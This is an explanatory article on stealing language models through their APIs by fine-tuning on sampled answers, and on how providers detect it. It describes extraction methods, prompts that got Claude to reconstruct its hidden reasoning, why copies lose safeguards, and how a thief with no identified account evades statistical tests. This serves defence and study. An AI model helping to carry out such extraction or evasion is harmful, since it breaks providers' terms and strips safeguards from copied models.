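# Model stealing through an LLM's API: what a fine-tuning adversary can take and what a detector can see

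## The parties, the API and the kind of theft in question

Companies that train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly keep the models on their own computers and sell access over the internet. A customer sends text and gets text back. Some customers train a different model on the answers. When they do this without the seller's permission, security researchers call it model stealing or model extraction. The copier never accesses the seller's files and takes only text, which it has usually paid for, so the theft can look much like ordinary business while it is happening.

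### What the customer sees

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters or weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get 0.95 and "a" 0.01, with tens of thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. To write an answer, the computer draws one token at random according to these next-token probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. This drawing is called sampling. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

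P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Because of the random draw, the same prompt can produce different answers on different days, and a single answer gives little information about the probabilities behind it.

Customers' software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for sending requests and receiving replies. To use it, a customer opens an account, gives payment details and receives an API key, a long secret string that is sent with every request to identify the account to bill. The company that runs the model can log the prompt, the answer, the time, the account and the sender's network address. However, the account holder may not be the person or firm that ends up with the answers.

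*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) lists the training data, the next-token probabilities and the architecture (the layout of the model's internal computations) as hidden from the customer. Some APIs, however, have returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens.

### A firm buys 50,000 answers

Suppose a small software firm wants to sell a coding assistant. It has far too little money to train a language model from scratch, so it downloads a base model whose developer has published the weights. It then sends 50,000 programming questions to a large AI company's API, stores the answers, and fine-tunes the base model on them. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts its weights so that it produces text more like those examples.

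The AI company is the provider, and the model it sells access to is the source model. The firm is the stealer if it had no permission. Its coding assistant is the suspect model, even before anyone has established that copying took place. The detector is whoever tries to find out whether it did, usually the provider but sometimes an outside auditor.

The firm is invented, but its budget is plausible. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) spent less than $500 on 52,000 instructions with answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They fine-tuned a base model of 7 billion parameters on this data in three hours on eight graphics processors, for under $100. Five of the student authors then compared the two models' answers blind, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. The trial was small, and the team was judging its own model. Alpaca was also an open academic project, but the project showed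 how little money the method needs.

The firm could also get the model's answers without querying the API. Gudibande and colleagues used roughly 90,000 ChatGPT dialogues that users had posted on ShareGPT, a public website. A provider searching its logs for those conversations would find them under the original users' accounts.

### What the contract forbids

Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and most of it is unremarkable. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which objects to unauthorised distillation by competitors, notes that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for their customers. The firm differs from a legitimate distiller in that its contract does not allow the distillation.

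The contracts are fairly similar. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement gives the customer ownership of all output but prohibits using it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. It allows two exceptions: a customer may train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided it does not distribute them, and may fine-tune OpenAI's models through OpenAI's service. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also give the customer ownership of outputs, and they prohibit training competing models without express approval or helping a third party to do so. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibit developing competing models and, separately, trying to extract parameter weights. Anthropic gives partly commercial and partly safety reasons for its restriction in *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, noting that a model trained on Claude's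 answers does not inherit Claude's safeguards and that Anthropic cannot see how anyone uses it.

The firm owns its 50,000 answers and could print them in a book, but the provider's terms forbid it from training its coding assistant on them. Proof that a suspect model was trained on such answers does not by itself prove a breach, because the model might fall under an exception, or its developer might have got the answers from a public website and never accepted the terms.

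### The threat model

Security researchers begin with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can submit prompts and read outputs, cannot see the model's internals, may have a limited number of queries, and wants to train a substitute that behaves like the original. The firm fits this description, though some details still need to be filled in.

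In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) distinguish two goals an attacker can have. An attacker seeking accuracy wants the copy to do as well as the original on some kind of task, while one seeking fidelity wants the copy to give the same output as the original on every input. The firm wants accuracy, because it is selling a coding assistant and does not care whether its model writes the same poems as the source model.

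A good copy need not agree with its original very often, which matters to a detector. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied a question-answering system built on BERT, a language model that Google had released publicly. On a standard test, the copy scored 86.1 and the original 90.6 on a 100-point measure of word overlap with the correct answer. But on new garbled questions like those used for the copying, the two models' answers overlapped by only 59.2. Systems trained separately on the original data reached 53.0 with one another on such questions, so copying added only about 6 points. The effect was clearer in translation. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, found that their copies resembled the originals more closely than two systems trained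 on identical data resembled each other.

**Access.** The firm has the same access as any paying customer: it sends prompts and receives text, through one or more accounts. It doesn't get the model's weights, and it can make a copy without output probabilities. When Krishna and colleagues used only the predicted label instead of the full set of probabilities, their copy's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3% on a sentiment task and by less than one percentage point on two others. Those tasks had only a few possible labels, so a single label already carried much of the information. Wallace and colleagues had only translated text, and their copies still came close to the originals.

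**Knowledge.** The firm does not know the source model's architecture or training data. Wallace and colleagues simulated the theft of a translation model by a copier that used a different architecture and three times as many source sentences, unrelated to the original's. The original scored 34.6 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, and the copy scored 33.8. The firm does know what work it wants its assistant to do, and can choose prompts that cover it.

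The adversary can pay for the API's answers and some rented computers, and it got the base model for free. The provider's rate limits slow it down.

### Stolen weights and recovered parameters

Two other kinds of theft have similar names. In the first, someone copies the weight files by breaking into the provider's computers or with an employee's help. The thief then has an exact copy of the source model and doesn't need the API. The evidence would be in server records and access controls, not in query logs.

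The second uses the API to work out the model's parameters. For simple models this can be easy. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked logistic regression, which weighs d input values and returns a confidence between 0 and 1. Such a model has d + 1 unknown parameters, and each returned confidence gives one equation, so d + 1 queries are generally enough to solve for all of them. It took them 650 queries and 70 seconds to produce an exact equivalent of a model they had trained on Amazon's service.

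An attacker can recover much less of a large language model. Carlini and colleagues exploited the last step of the computation, in which the model multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix W of size l × h to get one score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. Since h is far smaller than l, all the possible lists of scores lie in a space of only h dimensions. An attacker who collects more than h of these lists can find h by counting the independent ones, because the rest are combinations of them. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count stopped rising at 2,048, the true value of h. The attacker can also recover W from the same data, up to an unknown h × h transformation.

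"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers recovered only the hidden dimension, h, and estimated that the layer's full weight matrix would cost under $2,000. But one layer is a small part of a model. The attack depended on APIs that returned token probabilities or let customers adjust the scores, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after learning of it. Zhao and colleagues consider complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

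| | Fine-tuning on answers | Taking the weight files | Recovering parameters by queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A model that does similar work | The source model itself | Exact values of some parameters |
| Access | Text through the API | The provider's computers or staff | An API that reveals token scores, directly or indirectly |
| Knowledge | The tasks it wants covered | Where the files are and who guards them | The mathematical form of the last layer |
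| Budget | Answers, a base model, some computing | The cost of a break-in or an insider | Under $20 for the last layer of ada or babbage |

The targets of research have changed with the market. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues mostly tried to make equivalent copies of small models that returned confidence values. By 2019 and 2020 researchers were targeting language services, and they fine-tuned a public model or trained a new one on the outputs. Krishna and colleagues spent about $500 on their most expensive attack, and Wallace and colleagues came within 0.6 BLEU of the English–German services of Google, Bing and Systran. Alpaca appeared in 2023, followed by a wave of open models trained on ChatGPT's answers, including Vicuna, whose developers claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. But Gudibande and colleagues found that their own imitations, built on base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters,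 picked up ChatGPT's style without much of its factual knowledge, though imitating one narrow task worked far better. Their finding applies to the small base models of the time, and it did not reassure providers for long. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and the White House issued a memorandum in April. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, asked policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models further.

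### What a test result means

A detector who cannot watch the firm train its model has to argue from statistics. Suppose, for example, that someone suspects a coin favours heads. A hypothesis test starts by assuming that the coin is fair, which is called the null hypothesis. The tester tosses the coin 100 times and gets 60 heads. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in about 2.8% of such trials. This figure is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the coin is fair, which also depends on how common biased coins are.

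The tester should fix a rule in advance, say to call the coin biased at 59 heads or more. A fair coin reaches that mark 4.4% of the time, which is the test's false-alarm rate.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the 59-head rule detects the bias in about 62% of trials. If it lands heads 51% of the time, the power drops to about 7%, hardly better than the false-alarm rate. Getting back to roughly the earlier power takes around 10,000 tosses, so a bias one-tenth the size needs a hundred times the data. A detector can likewise need far more data when the stealer has mixed the bought answers with a lot of other text.

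For the firm's coding assistant, the null hypothesis is that it did not train on the source model's answers. The p-value is harder to calculate than for a fair coin, whose behavior is known, because nobody knows in advance how an innocent coding assistant behaves. An innocent assistant may resemble the source model because both learned from similar public text, or simply because both write correct code, and the degree of resemblance may differ considerably from one innocent assistant to another. Unless the detector has a sound way to find out how innocent assistants behave, a tiny p-value may only show that its assumptions about them were wrong.

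## How sampled text trains the suspect model

The firm with the 50,000 coding questions gets only text from the provider and must use it to train a model that programs about as well as the source model. Zhao and colleagues divide the work into generating queries, collecting responses and training a substitute. A careful copier also discards bad answers before training.

### From prompts to training data

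What the suspect model can learn depends largely on the prompts. Fine-tuning makes it behave more like the source model on the kinds of question in the training set, and has less predictable effects on other questions. The firm can take programming exercises from public collections or use a language model to write new ones. The Alpaca team started with 175 tasks written by people and used text-davinci-003 to write both the new instructions and the answers.

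A short script can collect the answers. Because sampling is random, the firm can send a hard question several times and get different attempts. In Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, a former Alibaba engineer explains that a team pays once for the solution to a hard problem and can then train on it repeatedly.

The firm can filter programs fairly easily by running each one against a set of tests and keeping those that pass. For a maths problem, it can compare the final number with a known solution. Essays and business advice have no such check, so a person has to read them or another model has to grade them. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes companies that write software to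 automate collection and specialist workers who prepare the material for training.

The prepared data can look rather different from the API's answers. Clubic reports that in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages, many of which o1 had not written.

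### What the training minimises

Fine-tuning makes small changes to the suspect model's weights to raise the probability it gives each token in a stored answer, given the tokens that come before it.

Write p(y | x) for the probability that the source model answers prompt x with y, and q(y | x) for the suspect model's probability of the same answer. With N stored pairs of prompt and answer, the training minimises a quantity called the loss:

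L = −(1/N) × [log q(y₁ | x₁) + log q(y₂ | x₂) + … + log q(y_N | x_N)]

The logarithms are natural. An answer with probability 1 under the suspect model adds nothing to the loss, and less probable answers add more. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and the loss splits into one term for each token.

The firm never learns p. But the source model drew the answers according to p, so with enough of them the average loss on a prompt approaches its expected value:

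E[−log q(y | x)] = −Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x)

The sum runs over all possible answers y. Adding and subtracting Σ p log p, and leaving out the (y | x) for brevity, gives

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term, H(p), is the entropy of the source model's answers, which measures how unpredictable they are. The firm can't change it by altering its own model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. So the firm can lower the expected loss only by bringing the suspect model's probabilities closer to the source model's, and in principle it can do this with text alone.

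To illustrate how these terms relate, suppose only three tokens are possible at some point in an answer. The source model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the suspect model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Next token | Source, p | Suspect, q | Loss if this token comes up, −log q | p × log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.2355 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.204 | −0.0811 |
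| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.609 | −0.0693 |
| Expected loss, and KL | | | 0.887 | 0.0851 |

The source's entropy here is 0.802 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Adding the divergence of 0.085 gives the expected loss of 0.887. A perfect copy would still have a loss of 0.802, because it couldn't predict the outcome of a random draw.

A customer who could see all three of the source's probabilities could calculate the 0.887 exactly from one request. A customer who sees only text gets one drawn token, with a loss of 0.693, 1.204 or 1.609. The standard deviation of these losses is about 0.31, nearly four times the gap that the training is supposed to close. Averaging over 1,000 draws reduces it to 0.01, which is small enough to make the gap clear. Token probabilities therefore reduce noise and the number of queries needed. In practice, a copier averages across different prompts instead of requesting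 the same token a thousand times, which works because the same weights produce the answers to all of them.

Text even has a practical advantage over token probabilities. Two models often split text into different tokens, so their lists of token probabilities do not line up, but the firm can retokenize plain text for its own model.

The derivation guarantees a perfect copy only with unlimited answers and a suspect model large enough to reproduce p, and only on prompts like those the firm sent. It also assumes that the firm keeps every answer. If the firm filters the answers, it trains on draws from p restricted to those that passed, and the suspect model moves towards that restricted distribution. Suppose the source model solves a problem in 60% of attempts. A firm that keeps only the successes trains its model to solve the problem every time, so on a task with a reliable check, the suspect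 model can be trained towards a higher success rate than the source model's.

### What the answers cost

APIs usually charge separately for the tokens a customer sends (input) and the tokens the model produces (output), at a price per million. For N prompts the bill is

cost = N × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

Prices differ widely between models and change often. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-priced model of late 2025, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If the firm's prompts average 200 tokens and the answers 800, its 50,000 questions use 10 million input tokens ($30) and 40 million output tokens ($600), for a total of $630. The Alpaca team paid about as much in 2023 for a set of similar size from a far weaker model.

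Filtering raises the price of each useful example. If half the programs fail their tests, $630 buys 25,000 useful examples, and four attempts at every question would cost $2,520. Long reasoning raises the price further, to $6,030 for the same 50,000 prompts at 8,000 output tokens per answer. Providers generally bill for reasoning even when they do not show it to the customer.

A company that trains its own models can still afford much larger campaigns. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to the Chinese developer MiniMax. If those exchanges had been as short as the firm's, they would have cost about $164,000 at the same prices. The real figure was probably higher because the campaign targeted agentic coding, where the model works through many steps with software tools and the exchanges grow long. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers,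 the result depends partly on how many outputs the copier can get and how much computing power it has for training.

### Grades and reasoning traces

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* notes that a student (a model that learns from another) can be trained on the source model's reasoning, or on its judgments about which answers are better and why, as well as on its answers.

A copier can use the source model's judgments for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored attempts. The suspect model writes, say, eight answers to a question, and the copier asks the source model to score each one against a rubric, or list of criteria. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely. Anthropic reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used Claude for this kind of rubric-based grading, and that copiers also use models like Claude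 to write the tens of thousands of tasks that reinforcement learning needs.

This kind of training is harder to detect because the suspect model learns from text it generated itself, and the source model contributes only numbers. The provider's model may have supplied much of the value even though none of its prose entered the training data.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the series of intermediate steps a model writes out before its answer. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. A student trained only on the answer has to learn to get from the question to 408 in one step. A student trained on the trace learns three easy steps that it can reuse on other numbers. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling transcripts of Claude's reasoning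 the most valuable kind of data for distillers.

For this reason, providers have begun to hide the traces or show only summaries, and copiers have tried to get them by other means. Anthropic described prompts in which DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. The resulting reconstruction may differ from the steps Claude originally took, but a student model can still learn from it.

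OpenAI tried to measure how much the exact traces help a student model. Each training run started from the same pretrained student and used a stronger model's work on coding and defensive cybersecurity. One version of the student learned from what a customer normally sees, which is final responses, summaries of the reasoning and interactions with tools. Another had the exact traces. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that students with exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning, the token-by-token training described above. Their advantage shrank after further reinforcement learning. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, students trained on summaries then did better except at the largest amount of computing OpenAI tested,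 where those with exact traces still led.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that, after reinforcement learning, data easily available from current APIs improved a student's reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. The full traces are still a good starting point, especially for a copier that can only fine-tune, but a company that runs its own reinforcement learning seems to need them much less.

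### What the suspect model learns

In 2023, imitation models seemed to copy mostly the style of their target. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the answers from Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models as equal to ChatGPT's or better, even though the models' knowledge was patchy. Increasing the imitation data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens brought the models little closer to ChatGPT, while using a stronger base model helped considerably.

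One reason may be that the loss counts every token equally. Most tokens in a chatbot's answer belong to phrasing and layout that recur across answers, while a fact may take up two tokens in one answer and never appear again. A small model can therefore lower its loss a good deal by learning ChatGPT's style, even if it picks up rather little of ChatGPT's knowledge.

Reasoning transferred far better. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model whose licence expressly allows distillation. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes distilling it into smaller open models using only supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, most of them with reasoning written out. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6%, against 79.8% for R1 itself. When DeepSeek instead trained the same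 base model directly with large-scale reinforcement learning, it scored 47.0%.

This is consistent with the earlier finding about facts, since a student model can solve a competition problem with methods that recur in its training data. The base models of 2025 were also better, and the training data consisted of 800,000 filtered examples with full reasoning instead of a collection of ChatGPT conversations.

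How much a student gains also depends on whether it already has the skill. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, fine-tuned small models on maths problems with answers and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Qwen2.5-0.5B gained 9.8 percentage points from 100 prompts and no more from 900. It could evidently do much of the maths beforehand and only had to learn the format of the answers, which Khilar calls elicitation. A larger model in the same family, Qwen2.5-1.5B, likewise did not improve between 1,000 and 4,000 queries on a harder test.

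SmolLM2-360M lacked the skill at the start, scoring 3.5% on GSM8K. It gained 7.5 points from 1,000 examples, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000. In this regime, which Khilar calls extraction, additional answers keep helping, though ten times the data only about doubled the gain. Campaigns designed to avoid detection gained less. The extraction figures come from one very small model on one test, with two random seeds, and the answers came from existing datasets instead of a live API. The exact numbers will not carry over to a commercial model, but the distinction between teaching a new skill and improving the use of an existing one probably does. It matters when assessing the damage, because a hundred answers may raise a test score sharply without teaching the suspect model much that it could not already do.

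A result from July 2026 supports the same conclusion. Penligent, a security vendor, describes an experiment in which the company CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. GPT-OSS-120B improved, but a second version, trained with hints that GPT-OSS-120B had generated for itself, did almost as well. If CTGT had measured only the first version, it could easily have credited DeepSeek V4 Flash with most of the improvement.

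Nobody outside the copier's company has such a comparison for a real campaign. Just Security, an online journal of national security law and policy, says a campaign's benefit is hard to measure from outside and expects it to depend on which capability the copier wants and how well it can use the data. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in a newsletter on AI research, argues that the 150,000 or so exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have a negligible effect on that company's next large model. The essay treats the 3.4 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot AI and the 13 million attributed to MiniMax as signs of much broader use. It also considers Claude's agentic work more valuable to a copier than anything earlier versions offered.

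MiniMax acted as if it agreed. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax presumably expected to gain something from the switch, but its speed doesn't show how much it gained. The most defensible view, from The Straits Times, is that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model does but can put selected skills into a smaller and cheaper one. That would be enough for the software firm, which wants only selected skills.

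### Whether a copy keeps the safeguards

Providers also object to copying for safety reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) warned more cautiously of copies without "proportionally robust safeguards", which could include copies that have some safeguards, but weaker ones.

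Part of the argument is clearly right, because someone who copies a model using only its text doesn't get the safeguards that sit outside the model. Some of these are separate programs that check prompts and answers on the provider's servers, and others are rules about who may have an account. Providers also sell the same capability with different protections. For example, Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe Anthropic's Mythos 5 as a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations.

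Refusals are harder to assess because the model itself produces them as text. A student can learn them like any other answer if they are in the training set. The firm's 50,000 questions are ordinary programming tasks, so the source model will refuse very few of them, and the filter removes those refusals because they fail every test. The loss in the derivation compares p and q only on the prompts the firm sent and the answers it kept, so it does not train the suspect model to refuse what the source would refuse.

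The suspect model's behaviour on dangerous requests then depends mainly on its base model and on any safety training the firm adds. Fine-tuning may also weaken a base model's existing refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, found that fine-tuning on harmless instruction data, including Alpaca's, made aligned chat models more likely to answer harmful requests. This finding concerns fine-tuning in general, so the same could happen to a firm that paid people to write its 50,000 answers.

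A model may learn a dangerous skill even when every answer in its training set is harmless. OpenAI points out that a model trained on many benign outputs about coding and defensive security may learn techniques that also work in an attack.

A copier can also deliberately collect restrained replies, so it partly chooses whether its model is restrained and on which topics. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer away from such topics.

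Anthropic's main example of the danger is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. This is good evidence that GLM-5.3 is easy to misuse. But the argument about distillation also depends on copying having made the safeguards weak, and there is little evidence that it did.

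News reports differ on how much Zhipu (Z.ai) took. The Tribune's account of Anthropic's October post says the company "extracted" cyber capabilities from American models. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report on the same post in The Straits Times, says only that Zhipu attempted to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3, and adds that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains the model's strength more simply. Zhipu kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and greatly extended its post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow initial training, which the company is very good at. The two explanations are compatible, because post-training is where a developer would use another model's answers.

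Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai intended to strengthen GLM-5.3's safeguards before releasing it and to reserve its most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. Fasano and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the model came out without meaningful safeguards against misuse. Models with published weights commonly have protections that outsiders can easily get round, because users can run the models on their own computers, where filters on the developer's servers don't apply. GLM-5.3 might therefore have compared just as badly with Claude even if Z.ai had never sampled an American model.

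CTGT's experiment with the financial model came closer to a direct test. The source model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, responds selectively to politically or otherwise sensitive prompts. Penligent reports that after training, the student was better at finance but showed no statistically significant sign of this selective behaviour on a separate set of sensitive prompts. That agrees with the argument from the loss, since training text about finance contains few occasions to refuse. However, the experiment covered only one student in one subject, and the test could have missed a small effect. Penligent warns against concluding that such behaviour never transfers, because other experiments have found students picking up hidden traits from a teacher's numbers, code and reasoning traces.

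## What the detector knows about the training data and the suspect model

After the firm stores its last answer, it does the rest of the work on its own computers. The provider cannot see which answers the firm kept after filtering, what other text it mixed in, or how long it trained the model. The provider has its own logs and, once the coding assistant goes on sale, the same access to it as any other customer.

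*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes what a detector knows along two axes, the training data and the suspect model. The paper is about watermarks, statistical patterns that a provider hides in its answers with a secret key. Watermarked text is radioactive if a model trained on it carries a detectable trace. The two axes are just as useful for tests without watermarks.

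A detector is supervised with respect to the training data if it knows the stealer's account and has kept every answer the source model gave that account. An unsupervised detector lacks this information because the stealer has no identifiable account or hides among other customers. Sander and colleagues consider the unsupervised setting the most realistic.

A detector with open access to the suspect model can run any text through it and read the probability of each next token. With closed access, the detector sees only the text that the model generates. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives everyone open access, while a chatbot on a website normally offers closed access.

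| | Open access | Closed access |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Run the stealer's logged answers through the suspect model and read the probability of every token | Send the stealer's logged prompts to the suspect model and compare its replies with the logged answers |
| Unsupervised | Run new answers from the source model, or a large part of the log, through the suspect model | Send prompts like those the stealer probably used and look for a watermark or a general resemblance |

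In 2024, Sander and colleagues knew of a sound test for unwatermarked answers only in the supervised setting with open access to the suspect model. With a watermark, they could test in all four combinations of supervised or unsupervised setting and open or closed access.

### Source share and degree of supervision

Two ratios turn this grid into a matter of degree. Let T be the suspect model's fine-tuning data, S the part of T that came from the source model, and C the detector's candidates, meaning the logged answers that the stealer may have used. Vertical bars stand for the number of items in a set:

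ρ = |S| / |T|

d = |S| / |C|

The source share, ρ, describes the training data, and a higher ρ generally leaves a stronger trace in the suspect model. The degree of supervision, d, measures how well the detector has narrowed down the answers the stealer used.

Suppose the firm's account received 60,000 answers, including second attempts, and the filter left 50,000. The firm adds 150,000 examples from other sources, so ρ is 50,000 / 200,000, or 25%. If the provider knows the account, its candidates are those 60,000 answers and d is 50,000 / 60,000, or 0.83. If it doesn't know which account to check and has to consider 100 million logged answers, d falls to 50,000 / 100,000,000, or 0.0005. ρ is 25% in both cases because the firm's training data is the same.

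The formula for d assumes that the candidates include everything the firm took. If the firm used a second account that the provider hasn't found, the numerator should count only the copied answers among the candidates. d can therefore be close to 1 even when the candidates include only a small part of what the firm took.

The source share also depends on whether one counts examples or tokens. If the answers the firm bought average 800 tokens and its other examples average 200, the source model supplied 25% of the examples but 40 million of the 70 million tokens, or 57%.

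*ModelShield* (Pang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) defines the same two ratios for a stealer whose queries the provider has on record, and notes that the stealer knows and controls both values while the detector knows neither. The provider can count the 60,000 answers in its log, but only the firm knows that it kept 50,000. The ratios are mainly useful for working out when a test should succeed.

They also miss some kinds of copying. The Shanghai researchers had o1's answers translated, so part of their training text appears nowhere in o1's logs. A copier that uses the source model only as a grader has a source share of zero.

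### The same theft among more candidates

Suppose the detector has open access and scores each candidate answer by the probability the suspect model assigns it, adjusted for how predictable the answer is anyway. Fine-tuning on an answer raises its score. Let δ be the average increase, measured in standard deviations of the ordinary variation between answers, and assume δ = 0.2, an invented but modest value.

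Only a fraction d of the candidates received this increase, so the average score over all candidates rises by dδ. The average of |C| independent scores has a standard error of 1/√|C|. Dividing the rise by the standard error gives the strength of the evidence:

z = dδ√|C| = δ|S| / √|C|

With the 60,000 answers from the known account, z is 0.2 × 50,000 / 245, or about 41, which leaves no reasonable doubt. With 100 million candidates, the other 99.95 million answers add noise but no signal, and z falls to 0.2 × 50,000 / 10,000, or 1. An innocent model would score at least that high about 16% of the time.

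The calculation favors the detector because it assumes that the detector knows exactly what an innocent model's average would be. With 100 million candidates, the copying moves the average by only 0.0001 standard deviations. Even a slight difference in topic or date between the logged answers and the answers the detector compares them with can easily move the average by more than that, and collecting more data does not remove this error.

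The detector also can't easily identify individual copied answers. In *Poster*, a short conference paper on detecting distillation, Chen and Du (2026) measured how well a suspect model predicted the source model's reasoning. They set a threshold that independently trained models crossed on 5% of individual answers, and distilled models crossed it on only 8.6%. At these rates, a detector searching the provider's log would flag about 4,300 of the answers the firm used and 5 million that it didn't. Chen and Du got strong evidence only by adding up the scores over a whole set of questions.

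Sander and colleagues measured the effect of d with membership inference, which tests whether particular texts were in a model's training data. They took 5,000 answers used in the fine-tuning, mixed them with more and more answers that had not been used, and compared the suspect model's predictions on the mixture with its predictions on fresh text. The test gave p-values below 0.00001 when d was above 2%, which corresponds to 5,000 copied answers among fewer than 250,000 candidates. It stopped working below 2%, and the firm's d of 0.05% is forty times lower than that.

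A watermark puts the same secret pattern in everything the source model writes, so the detector can look for the pattern using new text and doesn't have to find the stolen answers.

### Reading probabilities or reading replies

Suppose an innocent coding assistant would give a certain token a probability of 0.85, and the firm's assistant gives it 0.90. With open access, the detector can read the 0.90 from a single request. With closed access, it sees only whether the token appears in each reply, and it needs about 200 replies for the difference to reach two standard errors.

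Closed access also prevents the detector from comparing the suspect model's reply with the logged answer token by token after the two diverge, because the later tokens then follow different text. With open access, the detector can feed in the logged answer itself and get a usable measurement at every position, which Sander and colleagues call the reading mode. They estimate that a confident test with closed access takes about 1,000 queries to the suspect model, and their main experiments used around 10,000, which a company selling the model could notice.

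Researchers label these kinds of access inconsistently. Chen and Du use "black-box" for access to generated text only and "grey-box" for access to token probabilities. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) uses "black-box" for access that can include output probabilities. A provider that wants to use a published black-box test on a text-only chatbot should therefore check which outputs the test needs.

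Even a test that uses only tokens can be awkward to run on a real chatbot. One of Chen and Du's signals is how often the suspect model's most likely next token matches the source model's, given the source model's preceding text. To measure this through a text-only service, the detector would have to submit the start of an answer, request one more token, and repeat this for every position. The service would also have to let customers write the start of the model's reply.

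### Four questions about copying

To detect copying as it happens, a provider needs the current queries from all its accounts. It doesn't need the suspect model, which may not exist yet. Khilar studied what a provider can learn from the queries alone when payment and network data don't link any of the accounts. The resulting monitor detects groups of accounts that shift towards the same topics together. But a customer who tests the source model from ten accounts can look much like a stealer.

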